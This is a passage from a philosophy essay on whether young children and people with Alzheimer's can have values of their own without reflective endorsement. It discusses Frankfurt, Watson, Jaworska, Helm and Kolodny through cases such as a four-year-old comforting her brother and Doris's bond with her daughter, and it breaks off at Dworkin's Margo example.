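# Caring without reflective endorsement in young children and people with dementia

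## Reflective endorsement, and people who may be unable to give it

Philosophers of agency ask what makes a desire a person's own rather than something that merely happens in her. One influential answer is reflective endorsement, the view that a desire is her own if she approves of it after stepping back to consider it. Most adults can do this at least some of the time. Young children and many people with dementia seem to do it rarely or not at all, yet their attachments to people and things look like more than passing wants. Whether these attachments are values of their own, and how much weight other people should give them, are questions in moral psychology, the ethics of dementia care, and theories of what people would want under better conditions.

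A four-year-old girl might bring her baby brother her own blanket when he cries, go quiet when he is ill and get angry with a cousin who takes his rattle. If asked why, she would say that he is sad, or that he is her baby. She would not say that she has considered her concern for him and found it worth having, and if asked whether it is worth having, she would probably not understand the question.

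Doris is in her eighties and in the middle stage of Alzheimer's disease, and her daughter Debbie made a documentary about her. In *Holding on to Reasons of the Heart*, Franklin-Hall and Jaworska write that Doris no longer knows Debbie is her daughter and wonders whether they went to elementary school together. She still wants Debbie to be happy and well, and she wants her near. "There's something close that's still with me and I'm grateful for it," she says. Doris can't examine her own motives at length, but she may still be capable of some kinds of reflection. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska take her gratitude as a sign that the bond itself matters to her, as well as Debbie.

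### Desires about desires

The best-known version of the endorsement view comes from Harry Frankfurt's paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*). In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. The first-order desire that moves someone to act is her will. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition.

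Frankfurt needs this last term because people can want a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving for a drug to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, and for Frankfurt only second-order volitions make someone a person.

His main example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug and also wants to refrain, but whose craving overpowers him every time. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. By forming that volition, he identifies himself with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the craving. He can therefore sensibly say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, although both desires are literally his.

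A second addict lacks this volition. He has the same physiology and perhaps the same conflicting desires, but does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton. A wanton may have "rational faculties of a high order" and use them to work out how to get what he wants, but he never asks what he would like his will to be.

Frankfurt mentions children only briefly, writing that the class of wantons "includes all non-human animals that have desires and all ...", and perhaps some adults. He names no age, offers no evidence about children and does not mention dementia, so the paper leaves open whether a four-year-old is a wanton. His conditions are also less demanding than the word "reflection" suggests. A second-order volition may be capricious, it need not rest on a moral view, and a person's will may match it without forethought or struggle. Still, Frankfurt holds that only a creature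 with reason can become critically aware of its own will, and one would doubt that a four-year-old has this awareness.

If she is a wanton, her wish to comfort her brother is no more truly hers than her wish for a biscuit, because on Frankfurt's theory only a second-order volition could make it so. Either wish may be the stronger at a given time. Frankfurt uses "person" for whatever people find most important and most problematic in their own lives. Saying that she is not a person in this sense does not deny that she is human or that her pain matters, but it does imply that she lacks a great deal.

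Frankfurt later revised the theory. As Helm reconstructs the revised view in *Freedom of the Heart*, a desire is a person's own when she endorses it wholeheartedly, meaning that she has no inclination to change the endorsement. Frankfurt also requires that she accept her own contentment on self-conscious reflection, because otherwise he could not distinguish it from apathy. The revision therefore makes the theory's requirements no easier for the girl to meet, even though small children seldom have this kind of inner conflict.

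### What makes a desire internal

Philosophers use "internality" for the property that makes a desire or attitude truly a person's own and not merely something that occurs in her. When a bus lurches and throws a passenger forward, her body moves, but she did not make the movement. Frankfurt thought that some desires are like this. In *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, Gorman defends the comparison against critics such as Terence Penelhum, who objected that a desire which exists and is nobody else's must belong to the person who has it. Penelhum is right in the plain sense of "belong", as Frankfurt grants, but they still disagree about whether the word has a further sense worth keeping. Gorman's evidence that it does includes testimony from people with compulsions and tics, such as the writer Josh Hanagarne, who described his Tourette's syndrome as a separate being and named it Misty.

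Testimony of this kind shows how a motive feels, but a motive can be someone's own whether or not it feels that way. Gorman takes this distinction from Agnieszka Jaworska, a philosopher who argues that young children and people with Alzheimer's have values of their own. If a person sincerely identifies with a motive, that is some evidence that it is their own, though it can mislead. The distinction matters for the girl and Doris because neither can say much about which motives she identifies with, and her silence is not evidence that a motive is not her own.

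Theorists disagree about which mental states are internal. Frankfurt proposes endorsement, others propose plans or value judgements, and Jaworska proposes caring, a lasting emotional investment that on her account needs no reflection. Gorman argues that all these states share approval, and that a kind of state is internal if anyone it moves also likes, to some degree, being moved by it. The approval need not be conscious. A person approves of a motive if she would find some appeal in acting on it were she to reflect, with the rest of her mind unchanged. This condition is modest for an adult who has not yet reflected, but odd for a child who cannot, because it depends on how the child would respond if she had an ability she lacks.

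Dropping the hierarchy of desires, as Watson (1975) did in *Free Agency*, might avoid the difficulty. Watson asked why a second-order volition should have any special authority. It is only another desire, so it adds one more desire to the conflict, and a person could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones. Appealing to a third order repeats the problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson called the reply arbitrary. He argued that if commitment is what counts, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and there is little need for orders of desire. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for Frankfurt's 1971 theory.

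Watson replaces the hierarchy with a distinction between wanting and valuing. A mother whose baby is bawling in the bath may have a sudden urge to drown it. She gives the drowning no value at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Her values are the considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what she should do all things considered. They make up her standpoint. She can disown any part of it, but only by relying on another part that she keeps.

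The girl can do part of what Watson describes. He thinks that people who deliberate usually ask which action is most worth doing, rather than asking about their own desires, and a four-year-old can wonder whether her brother needs the blanket. But he defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would articulate, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as definitive of "the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He admits that articulate conceptions of the good are "something of a fiction" for most people, and settles for fairly long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend. The girl can't meet even this weaker standard yet, and Doris probably can't now.

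Watson does not say where he would place either of them. He mentions God, whose motives all come from judgement, and "the Brutes", who have appetites and perhaps passions but no evaluations. He groups fear and anger with the appetites, since they arise whatever a person judges to be good. In a footnote, however, he allows that most emotions, unlike lust, involve "some sort of valuation", and gives resentment as an example. Someone who wants to show that the girl has a standpoint could start from that footnote. They could also use Watson's remark, in the introduction to the 1982 collection, that higher-order desires keep a person from being a wanton only if she also cares about them. If so, endorsement depends on caring, and it is reasonable to ask whether caring alone could keep a person from being a wanton.

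### Capacity, autonomy and memory

Doctors and courts instead ask whether people like Doris have decision-making capacity, the ability to understand the options in a particular decision and choose among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four elements that almost all theorists accept: the patient can communicate a choice, understand the facts, appreciate what they mean for her own life, and reason. She may have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. The encyclopedia's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* reports a rough consensus in medical ethics that physicians must ultimately defer to a patient who has capacity, while someone else decides for a patient who lacks it.

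None of the four elements of decision-making capacity concerns the patient's view of her own motives. Frankfurt's wanton addict, who reasons well about how to get his drug, could probably meet all four. A woman who cannot follow an explanation of her heart medication might still be ashamed of her temper and wish she did not act on it. She would have some capacity for reflective endorsement even though she lacks the capacity to decide about her medication. Jaworska similarly distinguishes decision-making capacity from the capacity to value, which is the ability to hold values of one's own. She thinks many patients keep the capacity to value into the middle stage of Alzheimer's.

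Autonomy is a separate concept, roughly governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. Informed consent exists largely to protect it, and many bioethicists treat a competent decision as an autonomous one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the two are the same, because clinicians' tests of capacity developed mostly apart from philosophical theories of autonomy. Those theories were too abstract to guide practice, and most would have disqualified too many ordinary choices. Internality does not guarantee autonomy. Doris's concern for Debbie may be entirely her own although she can no longer plan how to act on it, so showing that the concern is hers does not establish that she should run her own affairs.

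Memory and reflection are easy to confuse because Alzheimer's damages both. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska distinguish explicit memory of events and facts from the attention, working memory and control of thought that make self-reflection possible. A person could forget most of her past and still ask whether she wants to act on the anger she feels now. The girl is roughly the reverse case, since she may remember last week's trip to the beach in detail but have no idea how to examine a motive.

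### Which children, and which stages of dementia

The relevant groups are children aged roughly two to six and people with mild to moderate dementia. They do not include newborns, who have not yet formed lasting concerns for anything, or people in the last stage of dementia, who may have none left.

Clinicians commonly divide dementia into three stages. In the mild stage, a person forgets recent events and loses words but manages most of her day alone. In the moderate stage, she becomes confused about dates, places and sometimes people, and needs help with money, meals or dressing. In the severe stage, she loses most of her speech and depends on others for nearly everything. This outline fits Alzheimer's disease better than it fits some other dementias. Hawkins points out in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* that Alzheimer's can advance very slowly, and not every dementia does. Franklin-Hall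 and Jaworska add that some dementias damage the emotions early, whereas in Alzheimer's empathy and the social emotions often last until very late. Any argument that depends on emotions surviving is therefore strongest for Alzheimer's.

Abilities vary widely within these limits. Many people with mild dementia can reflect on their motives and would pass Frankfurt's test. A six-year-old who asks her father to hide the sweets so that she will stop wanting them has something close to a second-order volition. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska hold that the ability to reflect on one's attitudes normally develops after the ability to care. If they are right, children can care for some time before they can reflect in this way, though how long is a question for psychologists. Helm uses the term "emotional wantons" for creatures that care about things but never concern themselves with what they care about.

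A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want if she were improved in specified ways, such as knowing more and thinking better. Theorists use the idea to find wishes that are safer to act on than people's actual ones, some of which rest on ignorance or muddled thinking. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a powerful AI should aim at. The designer of such a procedure has to decide which of a person's present attitudes it starts from. Suppose it starts only from those she endorses on reflection. If the designer applies this test to the girl, or to Doris as she is now, perhaps nothing passes, and her attachment is excluded before any improvement begins. If the designer applies it to an improved version who can reflect, the test relies on the judgment of a grown woman instead of the girl, or a healthy Doris instead of the ill one,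 and that woman may not care about the same things.

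## What caring is and why it may not need reflection

If caring about something is enough to make an attitude a person's own, the girl's concern for her brother could count as her own without any endorsement. Whether it is enough depends on what caring is. Harry Frankfurt thought caring was central to human life, and in his later work he treated reflection as part of it. In *Caring and Internality* (2007), Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of what he says about the importance of caring but tries to explain it without requiring reflection.

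### Wanting to go on wanting

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, contrasts caring with an idle wish to flick away a crumb. A man may be content to act on this wish, without any conflict in his will, and still not care about the crumb even slightly, because he would not mind if the wish disappeared. People who care about something want to go on wanting it, at least until they have got it. They feel they have slipped if they neglect the desire, and they tend to do something to revive it if it starts to fade. A novelist who notices that she hasn't thought about her book all week may feel uneasy and reread the last chapter to get her interest back.

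Caring in this sense connects a person's desires over time. She can be free of inner conflict for an afternoon without caring about anything, but without cares, her desires in March would have little to do with her desires in June. Frankfurt says that caring "integrates the self across time", and that someone who cared about nothing would play no active part in the succession of her desires. Jaworska agrees that caring has this role but disagrees with him about what integrates the self.

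For Frankfurt, caring is a desire about a desire. Quinn, reviewing *The Reasons of Love* (2004), quotes Frankfurt's statement that caring "manifests and depends upon our distinctive capacity" to have thoughts and desires about our own thoughts and desires. In Frankfurt's view, even wanting a thing for its own sake is not enough for caring. He can want an ice cream simply for the pleasure of eating it without the ice cream being important to him.

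So a creature without this capacity cannot care about anything. Frankfurt thinks small children lack it. He calls them "wantonly unreflective", like non-human animals, and says they act on whichever impulse is most insistent. If the four-year-old is still a small child in his sense, she does not care about her brother, even if her parents would say she does.

Helm doubts that attitudes of this kind are either sufficient or necessary for caring. A man may want, without any inner resistance, to have an effective desire to help the victims of a distant famine, and still not care about them. A housewife of the 1950s may take great pride in a well-run house without ever having asked herself whether she wanted to stay at home. Helm was criticizing an earlier version of Frankfurt's account, in which caring required a wholehearted decision. The housewife is less of a problem for the 2005 version,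 since she might want to go on caring about her house without having decided anything. The man is still a problem, because he could want to keep his desire to help, and even set himself reminders so that it doesn't lapse, while feeling nothing at the news from the famine.

### The argument from young children and people with Alzheimer's

Jaworska thinks that Frankfurt's account gives the wrong answer about the people it excludes. Packard (2023), in *Marginal Agents*, summarises her reasoning, which one can lay out in five steps:

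1. Young children and many people with Alzheimer's disease care about things.
2. Many of them lack the reflective attitudes on which Frankfurt makes caring depend.
3. So caring does not consist in those attitudes.
4. If a person cares about something, her caring is always internal, that is, truly her own.
5. So an attitude can be internal without reflection.

The argument works only if the same people care and lack the reflective attitudes at the same time. It would not be enough if patients in the mild stage cared but only patients in the severe stage had stopped reflecting. Jaworska's conclusion is also fairly modest, since she needs to show only that a desire can be a person's own without being endorsed. An adult's desire to give up smoking might still be her own because she endorses it.

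Some of what looks like caring in young children may be attachment. Wonderly (2016), in *On Being Attached*, describes a two-year-old, Blake, who has a fluffy red blanket. He won't let his mother wash it and rejects an almost identical one. On his first day of pre-school he stands in a corner until she fetches it from the car. Wonderly says that Blake is attached to the blanket, meaning that he feels a need for this particular thing and feels less safe and less capable without it. Attachment is largely about the attached person's own security, whereas caring is about its object. Much of what toddlers do with their parents, such as clinging to them and crying when they leave, could be only attachment. The four-year-old is a better example of caring because she gives away a blanket that comforts her so that someone else will feel better. Doris's wish to have Debbie near might also be attachment,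 but her wish that Debbie be happy is harder to explain that way.

It is less clear that such people lack the reflective attitudes. Frankfurt writes that higher-order responses "need not be especially thoughtful, or even entirely overt", and that people may have them hastily and without full awareness. He thinks people accept their own motives by default, so effortlessly that they generally don't notice it. A defender of reflection could therefore say that the girl has accepted her concern for her brother without articulating it, although Frankfurt would have to withdraw his remark about small children to say so.

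Much then depends on what an implicit higher-order attitude is. It may be only an absence of resistance, so that the girl wants to comfort her brother and doesn't resist that desire. But in that sense she also accepts her desire for a biscuit, and a cat accepts its desire for a bird, so this kind of acceptance doesn't distinguish caring from wanting. Alternatively, she might have a real desire to keep her concern, which she can't put into words. That desire should then affect what she does. Suppose she becomes absorbed in a game, remembers that her brother is ill and runs upstairs to look at him. The simpler explanation is that she is worried about him. One could add that she felt her concern lapse and wanted it back, but this would explain nothing more about why she runs upstairs.

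The emotions people feel about themselves are better evidence for the view that caring requires reflection. Helm argues that pride, shame and remorse are evaluations of one's own motives, and that someone can have them without deliberating about who she wants to be. On this view, a child who is ashamed of pinching her brother might have an attitude to her own spite, though she might just be ashamed of the pinch. It is an empirical question when children begin to feel such emotions about their motives, and the answer could change our view of which children lack reflective attitudes. The view that caring consists in those attitudes would still fail, because Helm analyses them as caring that one cares, so each care would require another without end.

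Doris is not a clear example for Jaworska, because she is grateful for her bond with Debbie, and that gratitude is already an attitude towards her own caring. Her case is good evidence that caring can survive the loss of much memory and reasoning. Showing that caring can exist without reflection would require a patient who has also lost that kind of gratitude, or a child who has not yet developed it.

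Packard reports a second argument, based on the fact that people sometimes discover that they care about something. For example, a man who has told everyone he is glad to have left his home town reads that the council is closing the school there, and is upset for days. Jaworska argues that if caring required him to have endorsed it already, he would have had nothing to discover. This argument works well against the idea that caring requires conscious endorsement, but less well against the idea that it requires higher-order desires that can go unnoticed, since the man might discover those too.

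### How caring could make an attitude one's own

Much of the argument depends on the claim that cares are always internal. According to Packard, Jaworska holds that nobody can be "a passive bystander to one's caring attitude". Frankfurt also uses the word "bystander", for people who have obsessional thoughts or wild impulses, such as an impulse to jump out of the window. People can watch these thoughts and impulses happening in them. It is hard to see how the girl could watch her concern for her brother in that way, since part of caring about him is being upset when he is hurt. If she observed her distress with complete detachment, we would doubt that she was distressed about him at all.

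A follower of Frankfurt could reply that Jaworska uses "caring" in two senses. In Frankfurt's sense, caring is internal because it includes a commitment to one's own desire. Without that commitment, what remains is not obviously internal. The girl may care in the everyday sense, but we would still need to explain why that kind of caring belongs to the person who does it. This objection is fair, and the remark about bystanders doesn't fully answer it, so Jaworska needs a positive account of caring.

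Her account begins with emotions. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska, who build on the 2007 paper, say that to care about something is to be emotionally invested in it, so that what happens to it produces a connected pattern of feelings. Someone who cares about a university worries when it is in trouble, gets angry with people who damage it, is relieved when the danger passes, and would mourn if it closed. These feelings make sense only together, since relief that the university had survived would be baffling in someone who had never minded whether it did. The girl shows the same kind of pattern when she goes quiet during her brother's illness and cheers up as he recovers, and she doesn't need to have a view of her own feelings to do so.

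Through these emotions together, a person experiences their object as something that matters. On Jaworska's account, the brother's importance to the girl consists in her repeatedly worrying, rejoicing and getting angry on his behalf. She does this without first concluding that he is important. Caring about him also makes her vulnerable, because she suffers when things go badly for him.

Her feelings also affect what she does next. Wonderly quotes Jaworska as writing that the importance of the object can "function to support stable intentions, plans, and policies concerning the object". An adult who cares about her father rings him on Sundays, sets aside money for his train fare and turns down a job abroad. She doesn't have to make each decision from scratch, because his importance to her keeps her intentions stable. Jaworska writes that such connections "weave the web of unified agency".

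The last step is from unity over time to internality. Asking whether a desire is truly someone's own presupposes that there is a someone, distinct from her passing desires and feelings. In a tradition that goes back to Locke, part of what makes a woman in June the same agent she was in March is that psychological ties connect the two. In June she remembers March and carries out intentions she formed then. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, had used this idea to explain why plans and policies represent where a person stands. If he is right, an attitude whose function is to create and maintain such ties is part of what makes her a continuing agent. She doesn't need to adopt it, because without attitudes like it there would be no one to do the adopting. A craving, which has no such function, is something that an agent who already exists has to deal with.

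This avoids the problem Watson found in the hierarchy of desires. On Jaworska's account, an attitude gets its standing from its role in a person's life, so it doesn't need to be endorsed through a higher one. The explanation is good, but it raises a difficulty about the people she has in mind. The girl makes few plans that last beyond the afternoon, and Doris forgets hers, so it is unclear how much of their lives their cares hold together.

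Caring probably contributes less to a unified life in young children and people with dementia than in most adults, but it contributes something. The girl looks for her brother when she wakes up and may save him half a biscuit. Doris's feeling for Debbie returns each time they meet, although she can't say what connects them. Here most of the continuity comes from the emotional disposition itself, and little comes from plans. Jaworska can also reply that her claim is about the function of cares, and a thing can keep its function even when it performs it badly. Still, a defender of endorsement may say that if an attitude is internal because of what it contributes to a unified life, an attitude that contributes very little is only slightly internal. Jaworska's view has no obvious room for such degrees, because it treats caring as always fully internal.

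### Does caring involve evaluation?

Philosophers who agree that emotions are central to caring disagree about how much evaluation it contains. Helm thinks the feelings themselves are evaluative. Caring about a goal means wanting it, fearing for it when something threatens it, feeling hopeful when it looks likely and so on, consistently enough that one could predict the next response. The pattern is rational in that a person ought to respond when things go well or badly for the object and ought not to respond otherwise. A man who says he cares about his garden but feels nothing when frost kills it owes an explanation. By responding in this pattern, a person treats the object as worth pursuing and as a suitable object of emotion, and Helm thinks caring about it involves nothing more.

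This also lets Helm say which feelings are out of place without appealing to endorsement. If someone's flash of irritation with a friend connects with nothing else she feels or wants, it may not reflect anything she cares about. He reserves "valuing" for something more demanding, in which a person is concerned with what she cares about because of her understanding of the kind of person it is worth being. That understanding can be implicit in pride and shame. In these terms, the girl cares about her brother, whether or not she yet values caring about him.

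David Shoemaker's *Caring, Identification, and Agency* (2003) also starts from emotional ties but puts more stress on motivation. Wonderly quotes him calling caring "the great motivator". He holds that what people are typically moved to do, upon reflection, ultimately depends on what they care about most in the situation. A woman deciding whether to spend the evening with her sister or on her tax return may have to think hard to find out which matters more to her, but her thinking doesn't create those cares. Someone who never thinks about their cares in this way may still have them.

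Shoemaker's later theory of moral responsibility separates caring from understanding reasons. As Packard explains it, responsible agents must be able to grasp the moral demands other people make on them and to be moved by those demands. Caring about others supplies the motivation. In one of Packard's examples, a two-year-old, Amanda, wants to share her toys because it will make her friends happy. She cares about them although she doesn't yet recognise the moral demands they make. A child can therefore have the emotional part of moral life before she understands moral reasons.

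Jeffrey Seidman disagrees. He writes in *Valuing and Caring* (2009) that "valuing just is caring", a line Packard quotes, and he takes caring to involve perceiving normative reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, as a friend's illness counts in favour of visiting him. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska borrow from Seidman's work on how caring shapes practical thinking. Someone who cares about something tends to see actions that would help it as "to be done", and is reluctant even to consider harming it. But the two reject his assumption that a person who cares must perceive reasons. She may still see an action as to be done while explicitly believing that it isn't worth doing.

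How far the two positions differ depends on what "perceiving a reason" means. When her brother cries, the girl takes the crying as calling for the blanket. If that counts as perceiving a reason, she meets Seidman's condition, and it excludes almost no one Jaworska wants to include. If perceiving a reason means having the thought that his crying justifies her action, the girl probably doesn't meet the condition. Her behaviour is evidence only that she perceives a reason in the first, weaker sense. Little follows from the word "valuing" either. *Five Theses About Caring*, by Aaron Smuts, also identifies caring with valuing, yet allows that animals can care and denies that caring reduces to belief, desire or an emotion. Jaworska's 1999 paper on Alzheimer's calls the ability in question a capacity to value.

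### Cravings, fans and unwanted cares

An account of caring should exclude passing cravings. Suppose a girl wants a biscuit at four o'clock, is cross when her father says no, is delighted when he gives in, and has forgotten about it by five. Her emotions are connected, so connected emotions are not quite enough for caring. The object also has to go on mattering to her, and the biscuit does not. She doesn't look out for it, and none of her later plans depend on it.

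A long addiction is harder to exclude. It can last for years, direct a man's attention, shape his plans and make him hopeful, frightened and angry in turn, much as Helm says caring about a goal does. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska distinguish addiction from caring in two ways. Caring involves emotions about the good of its object, and the addict feels nothing on the drug's behalf. Caring also requires dispositions that are continually present, whereas craving comes and goes with the last dose. These distinctions work for many addicts, but people also care about things that have no good of their own, such as winning a title, and some addicts think about their supply all day. If such an addict hates his addiction, Frankfurt's account more directly supports the intuition that he doesn't care about the drug, because he does not want to go on wanting it.

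Franklin-Hall and Jaworska discuss a sports fan who is glad when the local team wins, tense when the game is close and disappointed when it loses. His feelings form a coherent pattern around the team, but the team isn't important to him. They think Helm's account would wrongly count him as caring, so they add conditions that exclude him. When something is important to a person, she is continually alert to changes that affect it, and her feelings about it tend to affect her whole mood. She is also open to emotions about the distant future or past, such as hope and grief. The fan may not think about the team between games, and if it folded he would be sad only briefly.

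They admit that spelling this out is a "vexing question". Their conditions are all matters of degree. Frankfurt again has a quicker test, which is whether the fan would mind losing interest in football, and he would not. The stricter conditions also make it harder to show that young children care. A four-year-old's moods change quickly, and a passion for dinosaurs that lasts a month might be more like the fan's interest than a parent's concern for a child. Her feeling for her brother is a stronger case, because it has lasted his whole life and shows in many different situations.

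Jaworska and Helm explain unwanted cares better than Frankfurt does. Helm gives the example of a spurned parent who cares about his child but wishes he cared less. He may still wait for the phone to ring, read the local news from the town where his son lives and lie awake after hearing that the son has lost his job. Nobody who watched him would say that wishing he could stop makes him care any less, but that wish would count against his caring if caring meant wanting to go on caring. Helm allows that too much ambivalence would destroy this pattern of responses, so that it no longer made sense to say he cared, but the pattern can survive a good deal of ambivalence.

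Quinn reports that Frankfurt allows for people who love something while not wanting to love it, and describes their will as divided. In an earlier lecture, *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), Frankfurt says that if his children turned out to be ferociously wicked, he might regret loving them, but he suspects he would love them anyway. To fit this with his definition, he could say that the parent has both a desire to keep caring and a desire to stop. That may be true of many parents, but often his only evidence for the desire to keep caring would be that the parent does keep caring, and then the second-order desire doesn't explain why the parent cares.

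For most such parents, the unwanted care still seems to be their own, though Frankfurt could call it external, like the unwilling addict's craving, if the parent decisively rejected it. A pill that removed the father's concern for his son would change what he was like, whereas a pill that removed an addict's craving would rid him of a nuisance. The father might want to take the pill, and might even be right to. This supports Jaworska's claim that caring is internal even when the person repudiates it. It also shows that calling a care someone's own doesn't imply that they should keep it.

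### Do animals care?

If caring requires no reflection, some animals may care. Helm says that dogs and cats do, and they are his main examples of emotional wantons. A dog that searches the house for a missing companion, loses its appetite and is overjoyed when the companion returns shows at least part of the pattern. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska, who write about love rather than caring, are more cautious. They would not say that prairie voles or geese love one another, although these animals pair up and raise young together. They leave open the possibility that the most sophisticated animals love one another.

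Jaworska has more at stake here than Helm does. In another 2007 paper, *Caring and Full Moral Standing*, she argues that any creature able to care has the same moral status as a person. If a dog cares in the same sense as a four-year-old, it should have that status too, which few people accept. She could tighten the definition of caring to require, say, a richer understanding of the other's point of view or a larger role in planning, but each requirement that excludes the dog risks excluding a toddler. She would lose less by accepting that some animals care and have attitudes of their own, and looking elsewhere for what gives people their special standing. The argument about internality doesn't depend on anything special about human beings, so accepting that dogs care wouldn't affect it.

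### Love and the need for reasons

Seidman requires carers to perceive reasons, and Niko Kolodny's *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) sets a stronger requirement for love. It holds that loving someone consists partly in seeing one's relationship with her as a reason for loving her. On this view, a man who loves his sister believes that their relationship is of a generally valuable type and that this makes his concern for her appropriate. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska point out that he must then understand that people can love for the wrong reasons, and that if being her brother is a reason for him, it is a reason for other brothers. Kolodny accepts that children without these concepts do not strictly love their parents and have only "love by analogy". On the same grounds, Doris would not love Debbie if she can no longer see their relationship as one of a valuable type.

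One could grant all this and still say that the girl cares about her brother. In *Love and Caring*, Wonderly and Jaworska (2024) observe that love involves caring but that people don't love everything they care about, so the standard for love may well be higher. In *Early Relationships, Pathologies of Attachment, and the Capacity to Love*, Wonderly agrees with most philosophers that infants cannot love, although she thinks their bond with a caregiver can teach philosophers something about love. But Kolodny's reasoning is hard to confine to love. If an attachment is no more than an obsession or an animal bond unless it rests on a belief that it is appropriate, the same should be true of caring.

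Frankfurt sides with Jaworska against Kolodny. In *Some Mysteries of Love* he discusses Bernard Williams's case of a man who sees his wife and a stranger drowning and can save only one. Williams said that if the man looks for a principle that permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". Frankfurt replies that the right number of thoughts is zero. If the man loves his wife, his love already makes her being in trouble a reason for him to jump in. Frankfurt says that he loved his own children before he knew much about their merits, and that they are precious to him because he loves them. If love creates reasons in this way, a child can love without first recognising a reason to. However, Frankfurt holds that the heart of caring lies in the will and is "neither affective nor cognitive", so he does not put emotion in the place of reasons.

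In Kolodny's example, a biographer writes an admiring book about a woman, falls in love with her and marries her. Years later, an accident erases his memory of the relationship, but he still remembers the book's portrait of her. Kolodny thinks nobody would expect the man to still love her. Since the man still knows about her good qualities, Kolodny concludes that the relationship, not those qualities, was the reason for his love.

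Franklin-Hall and Jaworska then suppose that the biographer learns from his diaries, or from a friend he trusts, that he has been happily married to this woman for ten years. He still understands what marriage is and why people value it, so he now has the belief that Kolodny's theory requires, but he would not suddenly love her. There is clinical evidence that people with severe amnesia can keep feelings about particular people whom they can't consciously remember, and Franklin-Hall and Jaworska propose that love depends on emotional traces of this kind. This matters for Doris because Alzheimer's destroys memories of a relationship's sights and conversations early, and her love could outlast those memories if it doesn't depend on them.

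Doris is almost the reverse of the biographer, because she has a bond with her daughter Debbie without the belief that they are mother and daughter. Near the start of the 1994 documentary *Complaints of a Dutiful Daughter*, Debbie tells her that Doris is her mother, and Doris is astonished and asks how she can really be. When she tries to work out who Debbie is, she suggests an old classmate or perhaps a sorority sister, not a neighbour or a teacher. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska infer that she recognises Debbie emotionally as someone close and then searches her remaining memories for a relationship that would fit. She also seems to realise that Debbie matters more to her than Debbie's partner Frances, whom she likes as well. This interpretation rests on one woman's fragmentary remarks in a film that her daughter made, but it is plausible and explains the guesses better than the idea that Doris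 just feels warmly towards whoever is in the room.

The biographer example shows that believing in a valuable relationship isn't enough to produce love. It doesn't show that love can exist without that belief, so Kolodny can still say that Doris feels affection rather than love. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska give three answers. First, they say he overlooks caring. He treats love as either valuing, which requires a judgement about reasons, or brute desire, which is too crude. Caring lies between the two, since it is lasting, complex and able to guide practical thinking without any such judgement. Second, for readers who are not convinced, they add that Doris regards the bond itself as important, which makes her feeling very different from an infant's attachment. Third, they say Doris assumes that her feeling makes sense. She keeps looking for the history that would explain it, and they think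 that having this question is enough, even if she never finds the answer.

The last two answers help Doris a great deal but hardly help the girl. A four-year-old is unlikely to think that her love for her brother matters as well as her brother himself, or to wonder what justifies it. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska suggest that the standard may vary with ability, so that someone who can't evaluate her reasons may love without doing so, while an adult who can evaluate them and doesn't value her affection may not really love. By this standard, the girl could love her brother. But the same feeling could then stop being love because the person who has it has learned to think about reasons, which is a strange result. The case that young children love therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that caring is a third kind of attitude. In his theory, Kolodny gives no argument against that claim beyond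 assuming that there are only two kinds.

A critic could still ask whether it is only luck that Doris's feelings track the right person. If someone gave her a dose of oxytocin in a room full of strangers, she might feel warmly towards them and assume she had a good reason to. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska reply that this general warmth would be far less specific than feelings that come from decades with Debbie. A blind person reasonably relies on hearing and touch although they are less reliable than sight, and Doris may rely on her feelings in the same way. Other people also correct her by how they respond, since a daughter returns her affection and an acquaintance is more reserved.

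They concede that the illness makes Doris's love less valuable in some respects, because she knows less and less about Debbie and her love can't change as Debbie changes. But the relationship became easier in one respect. Doris's attitude to her daughter's sexual orientation had always complicated it, and Debbie says in the film that the disease brought her mother "down to basics". Frances was nice to Debbie and made her happy, and Doris now thought that was a good thing.

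## Alzheimer's disease and the capacity to value

Doris's illness left her with a kinder view of Debbie's life with Frances. Other families face harder changes, in which a patient wants something she would have rejected when well. Her relatives then have to decide whether her present attitudes are her own values or just passing feelings. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought people with advanced dementia can no longer form values that settle how others should treat them. Agnieszka Jaworska first wrote about Alzheimer's disease in reply to him, eight years before she published her account of caring.

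### Margo's interests

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's described in an article by a medical student, Andrew Firlik. Firlik, who used to visit her at home, calls her Margo. She said she knew him but never used his name. She read mystery novels, but her place in the book jumped around from day to day. She liked music and went to a painting class for people with Alzheimer's. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

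Dworkin then imagines that years earlier, while healthy, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she caught pneumonia now, her doctors could probably cure it, and she would go back to her novels and music. Dworkin argues that letting her die would serve her interests and respect her autonomy.

To show that it would serve her interests, he divides interests into two kinds. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a walk in the woods or being free of toothache. Critical interests concern what a person judges important, such as being close to her children or doing her work well. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, explains that people take themselves to be worse off if they fail to recognise their critical interests. A keen walker who lost interest in walking would find something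 else to do on Sundays. A mother who stopped caring about her children might enjoy her Sundays as much as ever, but she would dread the change if she could foresee it.

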